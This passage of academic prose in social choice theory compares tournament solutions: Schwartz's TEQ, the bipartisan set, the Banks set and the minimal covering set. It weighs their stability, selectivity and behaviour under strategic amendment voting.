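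Schwartz's rationale for TEQ clearly explains why an alternative loses, because it identifies a rival that could survive among the alternative's dominators and so threatens it. The bipartisan set is instead justified by a lottery. An alternative drawn from this lottery is at least as likely to beat an alternative drawn from any other lottery as to lose to it. A committee that needs a single winner can use the same lottery to break the tie, whereas TEQ provides no probabilities.

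The idea that defeats by weak alternatives should not count also supports stability. Under TEQ, adding one losing alternative can keep twelve others from being selected, as z does when it joins the 24-alternative tournament. Schwartz used a narrower definition, in which a challenger is weak if TEQ would not select it from the dominators of the alternative it beats. But it is hard to see why a group should ignore such challengers and still let a losing alternative determine which others win.

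TEQ's more distinctive advantage is that it lies inside the Banks set, so each of its winners can win a series of amendment votes under some order, even if all committee members vote strategically. The bipartisan set does not guarantee this. In the tournament of Brandt and Grundbacher, none of its nine alternatives can win under any order. Anyone who thinks strategic committee voting is the right test has a reason to prefer TEQ, although no stable rule could meet that test in every tournament. The minimal covering set is a possible compromise, because it is stable and always shares at least one alternative with the Banks set.

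With up to 14 alternatives, TEQ is stable and lies within the Banks set, so a group does not have to choose between these advantages. The bipartisan set is slightly more selective at some of these sizes. The two rules agree for up to five alternatives, but with six, TEQ selects more than half of them on average. A committee of this kind could still reasonably prefer TEQ for Schwartz's rationale. With more than 14 alternatives, TEQ's stability depends on the particular tournament, and checking the outcome may be impractical. The bipartisan set is then the safer choice unless the group values membership in the Banks set more than stability.
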